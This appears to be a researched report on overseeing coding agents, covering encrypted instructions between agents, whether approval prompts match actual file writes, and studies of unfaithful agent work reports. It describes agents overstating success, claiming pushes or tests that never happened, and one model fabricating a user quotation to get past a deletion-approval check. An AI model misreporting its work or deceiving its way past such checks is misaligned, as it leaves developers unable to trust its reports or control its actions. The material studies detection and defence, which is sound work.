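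The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, still used readable messages between agents. GPT-5.5 had encrypted them for a time, even when developers tried to turn encryption off, but OpenAI had apparently reversed this. Several developers also said some delegations failed because the system could not decrypt the message, even when both agents used the same model.

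OpenAI had not explained the encryption when The Decoder published its article. Some users suspected that OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training models on the instructions. The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate data to pass it between requests without storing readable text on OpenAI's servers. Privacy does not explain why developers cannot keep a readable copy on their own machines.

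The issue's author, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of a payment service, proposed that Codex save a readable copy of the message in the session history, while the subagent would still receive the encrypted version. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, an OpenAI contributor replied that the protocol was still under development and declined the change. The issue was still open on 25 July.

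A readable copy would be useful only if it matched the message the subagent received. The two would match if OpenAI's servers produced both from the same text, but they could differ if the model wrote the readable version separately, and a developer without the key could not check whether they did.

*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* advises developers to require approval before Codex creates a subagent, because it says the approval prompt shows the instruction before encryption. This is doubtful, since the harness has no readable instruction to show if the message is already encrypted when it reaches the developer's machine. A team that plans to rely on these prompts should test one first.

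The article also calls the missing text a compliance liability, because the European Union's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems. That requirement now starts in December 2027, and whether it covers a coding agent depends on how a company uses the agent. Without the text, a team already can't check whether the root agent passed a password to a subagent, or see how changes to its project notes affect the way the agent divides up work.

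Hyrax describes a separate change that is easy to confuse with the encryption. A setting called hide_spawn_agent_metadata removes four options, including model choice and reasoning effort, from the delegation tool shown to the model. Subagents then inherit the root agent's configuration, so a developer who had arranged for cheaper models to do the simple jobs could find Sol doing all of them. Despite its name, the setting restricts what the root agent can request rather than hiding its requests.

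A subagent's actions on the developer's files remain visible even when its instructions are encrypted. Subagents request tools in the same way as the root agent, and the harness can only carry out requests that are readable. In the login example, the log would still show the subagent extending the token's lifetime, but not whether the root agent told it to.

Claude Code saves its subagents' transcripts with the rest of the session. It can also record complete API requests and responses, which should include the instructions that subagents receive. But such records can be wrong about who wrote a message. Until April 2026, if a developer typed a message while viewing a running subagent, Claude Code left the message out of that subagent's transcript and attributed it to the parent agent.

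Codex users whose messages between agents are encrypted could ask each subagent to begin its report by repeating its instructions. This might reveal a missing restriction, but users could not check the subagent's account against the original message.

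## Whether a file-write approval prompt describes the write that happens

A harness needs a readable tool call to edit a file, even when encryption hides the instructions that one agent sends another. It can therefore show the developer exactly what will change. An approval prompt can still mislead, because the harness displays only part of the information it has, and because the file or the call can change before the write.

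### From the tool call to the write

When the model requests the edit to auth.py, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are programs the team has installed to check tool calls. A hook can block the call, force a prompt or let the call skip the prompt. Anthropic specifies that a hook's approval doesn't override the permission rules, so a matching deny rule still blocks the call. A narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule either, so if a team denies edits to a whole directory, a rule that allows edits to auth.py inside it has no effect.

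If the rules require a prompt, the harness composes it and waits for the developer's answer. The developer can attach a comment to either a Yes or a No. Claude Code gives the model a comment on a No as the reason for the refusal, but it delivers a comment on a Yes only after running the action. A developer who answers "Yes, but leave the token lifetime alone" has therefore approved the edit as it stands, including any change to the lifetime. In older versions, if the developer pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt, Claude Code discarded the comment and treated the keypress as permission for the rest of the session.

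The harness then opens the file and writes the new text. At this point Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the location its permission check approved.

### Where the words in a prompt come from

Anthropic's documentation shows an approval prompt for a shell command. The prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a notice that the command needs approval. The model wrote the description. The harness copied the command from the tool call and generated the notice after checking its rules.

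The description is no more reliable than a progress update, because the harness has not checked it. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined as `test`, so the description "Run the test suite" is accurate only if that script runs the whole suite.

Text copied from the call is good evidence of what the model requested if the harness copies all of it. In January 2026, the approval request that Codex sent to the VS Code extension and the Codex app did not include the command (Rao, 2026, *add cmd related info to exec approval request*). These programs could display only a proposed permission rule, and when there wasn't one, the developer saw an empty dialog. Rao fixed this by adding the command, the working directory and a breakdown of the command's actions to the request.

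Even a complete copy of a file-write call may not be enough for an approval prompt, because the call doesn't show which lines will change. It contains the whole new auth.py but not the old one. The harness has to read the current file and compare it with the new one to produce a diff, the usual display of removed and added lines.

The tool also has to work out where the file is. A path can pass through a link, an entry in the file system that leads to a file or folder stored elsewhere. Teams use links for ordinary purposes, such as sharing a folder between projects. When a path includes a link, a prompt that repeats the path from the call accurately copies the request but doesn't show the developer where the new text will go.

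Claude Code checks where links lead before it writes. If the path is itself a link, the editing tools reject the write and direct the model to the link's target, so the next call must use the target's name. If a folder along the path is a link that leads outside the working directories, the prompt names the file's real location. When Claude Code can't determine where a path leads, it refuses the operation.

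Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells developers using VS Code to review the tool's name and input parameters, which are copied from the tool call. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes an optional setting, added in October 2026, that requires approval before the agent reads a file outside the workspace. The approval card shows the full path and Cursor's reason for asking, both of which the harness supplies.

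### Approval before the write and undo after it

Many tools write to ordinary project files, such as auth.py, without asking first. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, agents can change workspace files other than configuration files without approval, and the changes save to disk immediately. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes similar behaviour for Copilot in VS Code, where edits listed as pending are already on disk. "Keep" removes the pending mark, and "Undo" restores the earlier text.

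| Tool and setting | An edit to auth.py | Edits that need approval first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks, then writes | Most edits |
| Copilot in VS Code | Writes, then offers Keep or Undo | Files that the developer has marked as sensitive |
| Cursor | Writes, then shows a diff | Configuration files and files outside the workspace |
| Codex in VS Code, default preset | Writes without asking | Files outside the workspace |

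In its default auto mode, Claude Code also writes auth.py without asking. OpenAI has separate settings for what Codex is technically able to do and when it must ask, so the absence of a prompt may mean only that the write was within the permitted area.

The order of writing and review matters when something uses the file before the developer has read the diff. If the login service restarts whenever its code changes, it may already be running the new auth.py while the developer is deciding whether to keep it, a risk Cursor warns about. Undoing the edit restores the file but doesn't reverse anything the service did in the meantime. Microsoft notes that restoring a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the workspace, doesn't reverse commands, network requests or deployments either. Copilot's list of pending edits also leaves out changes made by terminal commands and scripts, so a developer could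 click Keep on every item without seeing all the changed files.

The button labels can hide this order, because "Accept" suggests that nothing happens until someone clicks it. GitHub (2025) renamed Copilot's review buttons "Keep" and "Undo" to describe their effect better, but explanations of the buttons still conflict. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a tutorial about the same buttons, says that changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them." The reference documentation is more likely to be right because it is more specific, adding that running the application or its tests uses the changed files.

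Users of other tools have run into the same confusion. ivan_terrible, in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, asked what accepting a change in Google's Antigravity did when the code was already in the file. The reply was that accepting "integrates the proposed diff into your active file", which does not explain why the code was already there.

In spring 2026, Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* that Cursor edited files without asking, even though its "Auto-Run" setting was "Ask Every Time". A Cursor representative first replied that the setting covered only terminal commands and calls to external tools. After the user posted the setting's own description, which included "file writes", the representative agreed that the user's expectation was valid. The user also had no diffs to review after the edits, which Cursor acknowledged as a known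 bug. Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" for new users that May.

### What "always allow" covers

Many prompts include an option to remember the answer. In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, while permission to run a command usually becomes a saved rule for the whole repository and applies to later sessions. In Anthropic's example, the option shows the pattern "npm test *", which covers npm test with any arguments. If the developer approves several commands joined in one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval, up to five.

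Copilot in VS Code can remember an approval for the session or permanently. According to Microsoft, approval for a web request covers only the host shown, while approval for an edit covers the selected file or, where the prompt offers it, a folder. "Folder" means the nearest Git repository that contains the file, if there is one. A developer who reads a diff of auth.py and chooses the folder option has therefore permitted edits throughout the repository after seeing only one edit. Permission to read files is separate from approval for edits.

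A saved command rule also matches only the command's text. If the agent later edits the script that `npm test` runs, the rule still applies, even though the command now does something the developer never considered. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as a convenience, not a security boundary.

### Consent to a file the prompt did not name

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that several coding assistants showed approval prompts that named a different file from the one they wrote to. In some cases the model's reasoning had identified the real target, so the reasoning was more accurate than the prompt, which is the reverse of the usual concern about written reasoning. A harness that builds the prompt only from the tool call's arguments cannot use what the model identified in its reasoning.

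Google deployed a fix on 22 May 2026. AWS followed on 27 May with an update to Amazon Q Developer, and Cursor fixed the problem in version 3.0. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's reports but had provided no further update when Wiz published its findings.

Anthropic rejected the report in February as outside its threat model, the set of dangers a product is designed to resist. It reasoned that the user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the directory, and had then approved the edit. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped a warning in the edit dialog on 5 February, nine days before the report, after an internal review. Anthropic said the warning shipped in version 2.1.32, but Wiz's table of affected products lists a later version, 2.1.42, and Wiz does not explain the difference. Both accounts could be true if the warning covered some writes but not the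 one Wiz tested.

Anthropic's position rests on a sound idea. A tool that runs a project's code must at some point rely on the developer's judgement of that project, because a build script can do as much damage as an edit. Asking about the directory at the start lets the developer decide while they can still back out.

Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, though it acknowledges that it has no definitive answer. Its argument is stronger for the second approval, the one for the edit itself. If trusting a directory approved every later write, Manual mode wouldn't need to prompt for edits. It does so because a developer may trust a project but still want to refuse a particular change, which requires knowing which file will change. The harness can look up the real location before it displays the prompt, but the developer can't determine it from the dialog. Trusting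 the directory may count as accepting the project's risks, but approving an edit to one file doesn't approve an edit to another. Claude Code now refuses such a write or shows its real location, which meets this objection regardless of whom Anthropic considers responsible.

### Consent Integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines a property called Consent Integrity, which a tool has if its approval prompts are accurate. The idea comes from digital signatures, where "what you see is what you sign" requires the document on the screen to match the data that the signature covers. Hardware wallets apply the same idea to payments by using their own trusted display, so tampered software on the computer can't show one payment and submit another.

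Coding agents are harder to deal with in two respects. The agent may itself be compromised, and it is also the source of the description that the person reads. In addition, a payment is easy to read once decoded, but a shell command may need a lot of analysis before anyone can tell what it will do. Weng therefore places a mediator, a separate program that the agent doesn't control, between the agent and the machine. For every action with significant consequences, four conditions must hold:

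1. The mediator produces the description on the screen from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as a write outside the workspace or an irreversible deletion.
3. The agent can't draw on the dialog, cover it or answer it.
4. The approval permits only the action that the person saw described.

No mediator can fully meet the second condition, because no program can work out the effects of every other program. Weng's practical version of the condition depends on the analyser, the part of the mediator that interprets actions. The mediator must display every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify something, the mediator must label it uninspectable or high-risk.

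The label is necessary because, if the analyser can't read a compiled program and the prompt lists no dangers, the developer will probably conclude that there are none. With the label, the developer still gets a poor explanation but isn't falsely reassured. Weng's target is zero "silent approval bypasses", cases in which a security-relevant action runs even though the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor flagged the action.

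Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python and tested it on two public collections of commands written by other people. The first contains 1,330 risky uses of ordinary tools. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable and let the other 133, or 10.0%, pass silently. All 133 used programs on the prototype's trust list, the tools it can clear without a prompt. Weng attributes 112 of them to writes and basic operations that the prototype doesn't treat as dangerous when they happen, and the other 21 to limits of its analysis.

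The second collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the trust list, and would have prompted for 95.9%. A longer trust list would reduce prompts but let more risky commands through. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines commands only at the point of execution can adjust this trade-off but not eliminate it.

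A developer would have to answer about 96 prompts for every 100 such commands, and approval fatigue would soon make the answers worthless. An actual coding session might require fewer prompts, because the examples come from 6,503 tools, many of them presumably rare, while an agent fixing a login may use the same few commands repeatedly.

The prototype also caught all 22 attacks in a set that Weng wrote. Weng gives this result little weight because an earlier version had a perfect record on its own test set but missed common cases outside it.

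Weng assumes two essential parts without implementing them. The first is total mediation, which means the agent can act only through the mediator. Without it, an action could run undescribed and unchecked, so the first and fourth conditions would fail. The second is the protected channel for the dialog that the third condition requires. Weng tested the prototype with a simulated agent, not a commercial tool, and leaves open whether people would understand an accurate prompt.

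Weng describes existing dialogs as summaries written by the agent. That is too sweeping for Claude Code, whose prompt in Anthropic's example shows the actual command below the description. The difficult results also concern commands. An edit made through a dedicated tool is much easier to describe because the harness has the path, the old text and the new text, and can simply compare them. The harness can show every line that changes, though it can't predict everything the new code will do when it runs.

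### Tying an approval to one write

To meet the fourth condition, Weng's prototype ties each approval to a hash of the action, a short fingerprint calculated from the action's data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash. In each of three tests, the action changed after approval and the prototype refused it.

For a file write, the hash should also cover the old content, because what the developer approves is the difference between two texts. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining values end to end, the harness can calculate

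h = H( H(resolved path) ‖ H(old content) ‖ H(new content) )

Suppose auth.py has 212 lines and the proposed version adds one line, which calls the function that renews the token. The harness resolves the path, reads the file, shows the added line in a diff and stores the hash, h. When the developer selects Yes, the harness resolves the path and reads the file again, recalculates the hash from the content it is about to write, and writes the file only if the hash is still h.

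| What happens while the prompt is open | Part of the hash that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The harness writes the file |
| The proposed text now also extends the token's lifetime | New content | The approval is void |
| The path now leads to a different file | Resolved path | The approval is void |
| A colleague's correction arrives in auth.py | Old content | The approval is void |

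The colleague's correction is the easiest case to miss because the model's call has not changed, so a hash of the call alone would still match. But the call replaces the whole file with text based on the old version, so the write would erase the correction, although the developer approved only one added line. If the hash also covers the old content, it no longer matches, and the harness has to show a new diff and ask again.

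The harness also has to do the final check and the write as a single operation, for example by keeping the file locked during both. Otherwise the file could change between them.

Anthropic's documentation describes two partial versions of this protection in Claude Code. The tool checks that a path still leads to the approved location, and in auto mode it can deny a call if a hook changed the call's input after the review.

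A hash covers all of the new text, even any parts the developer didn't see, so the harness has to make the whole diff available before it accepts an answer. A standing permission, such as allowing edits for the rest of a session, can't be tied to a hash because the text of future edits doesn't exist yet. With that kind of permission, the developer can limit where the agent writes but not what it writes.

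## Work reports compared with the record of actions

An agent allowed to edit files for the rest of a session may change dozens of them before the developer next reads anything. The developer then usually starts with the work report, which a reviewer can check against the session's action log.

### Checking one claim at a time

As with a reasoning summary, the reviewer first splits the report into separate claims. The reviewer then finds the log entries relevant to each claim and checks whether they match its object, scope and state. The object is the file, service or branch the claim is about. The scope is how much the claim covers, such as one test or all of them. The state is the version of the work the claim describes.

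Suppose the report on the login task makes four claims:

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I added a refresh call to auth.py" | A write to auth.py that adds the call | Supported |
| "The mobile login has the same fix" | A similar edit to the admin login | Wrong object |
| "All the tests pass" | One run of the login test, which passed | Scope too wide |
| "The final version passes the login test" | A passing test, then another edit to auth.py | Wrong state |

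The last three claims are each based on something the agent did, so a reviewer who only confirms that there was a second edit or a passing test will miss the errors.

A single log entry can settle a claim that the agent edited a file. "The login no longer fails after an hour" describes an outcome, which the edit alone cannot establish, so the reviewer needs an entry in which the agent tested it. If the agent claims that it did not change the login token's lifetime, the claim holds if no log entry shows a change to it.

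Reviewers cannot confirm or refute some claims from the log. For example, the log may not record what a script changed. A careful reviewer marks a claim about such a change as unresolved, because missing evidence does not make the claim false. Studies of work reports differ in how they treat unresolved claims, and this affects their results considerably.

### False claims that agents admitted

The most detailed study of these errors, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), uses SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to have their work logged. It started from 1,221 passages that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had already labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which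 a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found.

Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them, the records did not establish the relevant state of the work, so the analysis of error types covers the other 339. Two authors sorted the claims independently and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) They used eleven subtypes in four categories:

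| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 pending to-dos |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
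| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated it as the cause |

A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a claim can belong to more than one category.

Overstated success takes three forms. In 110 claims, the agent described something as complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised that the code would work under a condition the code did not handle. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In the other 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent repairing a plugin tested its startup using a stand-in for the real program.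 Startup took 19 milliseconds in the test, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would now start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

Many of these claims came from agents that had done real work, so a reviewer looking for signs of effort would have found plenty. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, and its only error was the destination.

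The 69.3% figure covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, which may not be representative of all the errors agents make. A user soon discovers that a plugin still hangs, but may never count the to-do files or question an explanation of the bug. Overstated success is therefore probably easier to catch than other kinds of false claims, and its share of all false claims could be lower than 69.3%.

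Yang and colleagues also found that, after the user objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns, 19 calls and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times cover only when the agent was generating text or running tools, not when the developer was reading and thinking. Some of this work would have been necessary even after an honest report. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong repository would still have had to find the right one.

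Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% when the messages that first raised the problem were excluded. Users may have been annoyed by the broken software as much as by the false report, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

### How often reports contain false claims

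To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They had 435 reports after removing those outside the study's scope. One author judged every claim against the session's records, and another verified the judgements. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not label a claim unfaithful only because a test was missing.

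Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Unresolved claims did not count as unfaithful, so the true share could be higher.

Other studies report very different rates. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared each final report with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received. It counted a report against the agent only if those records contradicted a claim of completion. This happened in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. All nine were among the 40 reports that asserted completion. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure.

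*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, coding agents finish by recording success or failure, and separate tests check what changed in the apps. The agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with a recorded status. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The simulated customer could also check the result in the telecom tasks, which may have reduced false claims, but telecom was the only setting with this feature.

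Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives by far the lowest rate. During training, an automated classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of training environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

| Source | What counts | Rate |
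|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A report with at least one claim that the records contradict or do not support | 37.24% of 435 reports |
| Wang and colleagues | A final report with a claim of completion that the records contradict | 9 of 61 reports |
| Advani, AppWorld | A failed task that the agent recorded as a success | 75.8% of 1,879 failures |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | A clear-cut contradiction between the final report and the work | 0.18% of training episodes |

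The gap between 37.24% and 0.18% exists mostly because the studies count different things. SWE-chat counts a whole report if it contains even one overstated claim, and the average report contained almost six claims that the authors could judge. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it would probably not flag an agent that ran one test and wrote that the tests pass. The models and tasks also differ. The classifier's figures are better evidence of a trend between models than of how often a developer will read something false.

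That trend is downward, but Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems developers raised between February 2025 and April 2026. The two findings are compatible because the overall rate of problems per user message fell over the same period, so misreporting could have become less common even as its share of problems grew.

### What reports leave out

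A report can also mislead by omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured this in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions, so both studies of SWE-chat mainly describe one tool.

They compared the agent's stated plan, the action log and the final report. Since prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, they reduced all three to sequences of six action types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running a command). Here is an invented session on the login task:

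| Text or record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, P | Read auth.py, edit it, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log, L | The agent read auth.py and three other files, then edited auth.py | READ, READ, READ, READ, WRITE |
| Report, R | "I read the retry code, added a refresh call and ran the tests" | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Let LCS be the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and let |P| be the number of planned steps. Then

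divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

The plan and the log share READ and WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

Omission is the share of log entries that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (entries that a claim refers to ÷ all entries)

The report refers to the reading of auth.py and the edit, so omission is 1 − 2/5, or 0.60.

Recoverability measures how well someone could reconstruct the log from the report alone. In the study, a language model listed the action types implied by the report, and the score was the F1 between this list and the log, counting repeats of each type but ignoring order. In the invented session, the model would list READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. Two of these three items are in the log, so precision is 2/3. They match two of the log's five entries, so recall is 2/5 and the F1 is 0.50.

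Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The report matches the plan in all three steps and the log in two, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A negative value would mean the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.202, meaning about a fifth of the log could be recovered. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

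The high omission scores mostly reflect how brief the reports are. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match each claim to at most one action, so "I read all the test files" counts as a reference to one action even if the agent read twelve. The median session had 59 actions and the median report only four claims. A report with four claims can refer to at most 4 of 59 actions, so its omission, the share of actions it leaves out, is at least 0.93. The median omission in the study was 0.949, barely above that minimum.

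Omission was also only weakly related to the quality of the work. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

As with reasoning summaries, some omissions matter more than others. A report that leaves out a failing test or a deleted directory does more harm than one that leaves out three irrelevant files. The sessions included 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, but the study does not give a separate omission rate for them. Anthropic tests for one harmful omission, and found in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in its code unreported.

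A score that penalised only false claims would encourage agents to say less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by scoring an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. In one of their cases, the agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but it was missing from one, a button on a chart. A good correction would say that the button lacks the tooltip and keep the claim about the other six places, rather than withdraw the whole claim.

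### Reports that follow the plan

Reports in SWE-chat did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. Repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The report tended to be closer to the log when the agent followed its plan, and closer to the plan when the agent departed from it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences made little difference to the estimated effect.

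Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Repair then cannot be above zero. More generally,

repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

so the highest possible score rises as the agent departs from its plan, whatever the report contains. The invented session is exactly at this limit. Adjusting for length does not remove the effect. One way to find out how much of the correlation is real would be to replace each report with one from an unrelated session and calculate it again.

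The six action types are also coarse. In one real session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but every EXECUTE entry in its log was a text search of the test files. The claim and the log still match because both are of type EXECUTE. If the agent in the invented session had run such a search after editing auth.py, divergence and repair would both have dropped to zero, even though it still would not have run the tests.

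The cases that people checked by hand are more convincing. Besides the report about tests, they include one in which an agent said it had pushed its changes when its last command only displayed the state of the repository. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request when it had only inspected earlier test runs and read some files. In each case, the agent reported a likely next step as if it had taken it. These cases show that such errors occur, but not how often.

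### Using a model to judge reports

Checking reports by hand is slow, so both SWE-chat studies also used a language model as a judge. Unlike a probe, such a judge needs only the report and the session's records. The two judges performed very differently.

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the records that precede it, but not the user's later objections. It identifies the claims it can check and compares them with the records. Its checks follow the four categories of error and cover reported observations, the source of the evidence, the extent of completion and technical explanations. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons.

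For comparison, the authors gave the same model the same reports and records with only a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly drawn reports. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful claims. The counts in this table follow from the published precision and recall:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
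|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Plain request | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims and raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. It flagged, for example, a claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button, an error the plain request missed. One false alarm was about a claim that `npm install` had created a particular file. The command normally does so, and the human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

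Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, to decide whether the log supported each claim. They then judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model labeled 67% of them as supported, compared with 36% for the human coder. It labeled 37 claims as supported that the human coder rejected, and rejected 7 that the coder labeled as supported. Agreement was little better than chance (kappa = 0.185), so they drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Because the model labeled more claims as supported than the human coder did, that figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

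On the scale used for FaithDetector, these verdicts give a macro-F1 of about 55.5%. The studies differed in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give a verdict on a claim | Look for four categories of error and cite evidence |
| Evidence | Candidate actions from the log | The conversation and tool records before the report |
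| Claims | 99 that simple matching rules could not settle | 2,356 from randomly drawn reports |
| Human labels | Supported or unsupported, with no third option | Faithful or unfaithful, with unresolved claims left out |

Better instructions account for only part of the score difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5. They raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 12.64 points, but with the plain request it already scored about 25 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5. The remaining difference could come from the model, the evidence, or the claims and their labels.

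The labels probably matter a great deal. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first allowed a middle answer, "partial", the human coder chose it for 77% of the claims, so most of the sample was borderline. The later forced choice turned those cases into agreements or disagreements. Yang and colleagues left unresolved claims out of the score, which removed many of the cases where a judge and a person would be most likely to differ. Their annotators and detector also relied on the same idea of what makes a claim unfaithful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share errors, so labels from another team would test the detector more strictly.

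Model judges are known to be lenient towards confident reports. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on customer service conversations with five styles of prompt. None had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when given the full task specification. When the agent used phrases such as "successfully updated", the judges rated the task as more likely to be complete, whether or not it was. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the best AUC was 0.54, and the judges seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success.

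Simple classifiers that only count words or commands reached 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks they had not seen. However, they had learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark and would need new examples for a new tool or kind of work. The judges also had a harder task than FaithDetector, because Advani took the correct answer from a database the judges could not see, while the labels for FaithDetector came from the same records it read.

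All five of those judges are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may not share their weakness. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 99 hand-coded claims would help separate the effect of the model from that of the labels, but neither team has done so. Until someone does, a developer should not assume that a judge with a published score of 93% will score as well on another team's reports.

### Errors that need no intent to deceive

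Anthropic's classifier detects behaviour that the company calls "lying about its own work", but the classifier compares an agent's report with the record of its actions and does not establish why they differ. Most of the errors in SWE-chat can be explained by ordinary mistakes. An agent can miscount files, confuse two similar parts of a program, or push a fix without noticing that the pull request has already been merged. It can also reason badly, for example by concluding from a passing build that a feature works.

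Filtering a tool's output can also make an agent's report inaccurate. One agent asked to see only part of a code checker's output, saw the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line showed that the checker had run, but the agent had filtered out the part that would show whether it had found errors. A later run found one.

Sometimes a report accurately describes a version of the work that is never delivered. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.5 described safer file handling that it had added in its fourth version of a program. The benchmark had automatically selected the third version, which scored higher but lacked the change.

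Other cases are harder to excuse because the agent had already received evidence against its claim. Qwen3.6 reported that an agent it had built was complete and validated, and that all its citations worked. One round earlier, the evaluator had scored both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. Qwen3.6 may have ignored that feedback or failed to connect it with its claim, and the log is not enough to tell which.

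The strongest case for deception in these sources concerns an approval rather than a work report. During internal use at Anthropic, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Claude Fable 5.1 got past it by attributing to the user a quotation the user had never written. A miscount or a misread test result cannot explain this. A developer can still find such errors without settling what the model intended, because the session records show what the user wrote.

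## How developers read prompts and reports, and what automatic approval changes

Session records can expose a false report only if someone opens them, and an accurate approval prompt can stop a bad write only if the developer reads it before answering. Several studies have looked at how carefully people check these records and prompts.

### What people check

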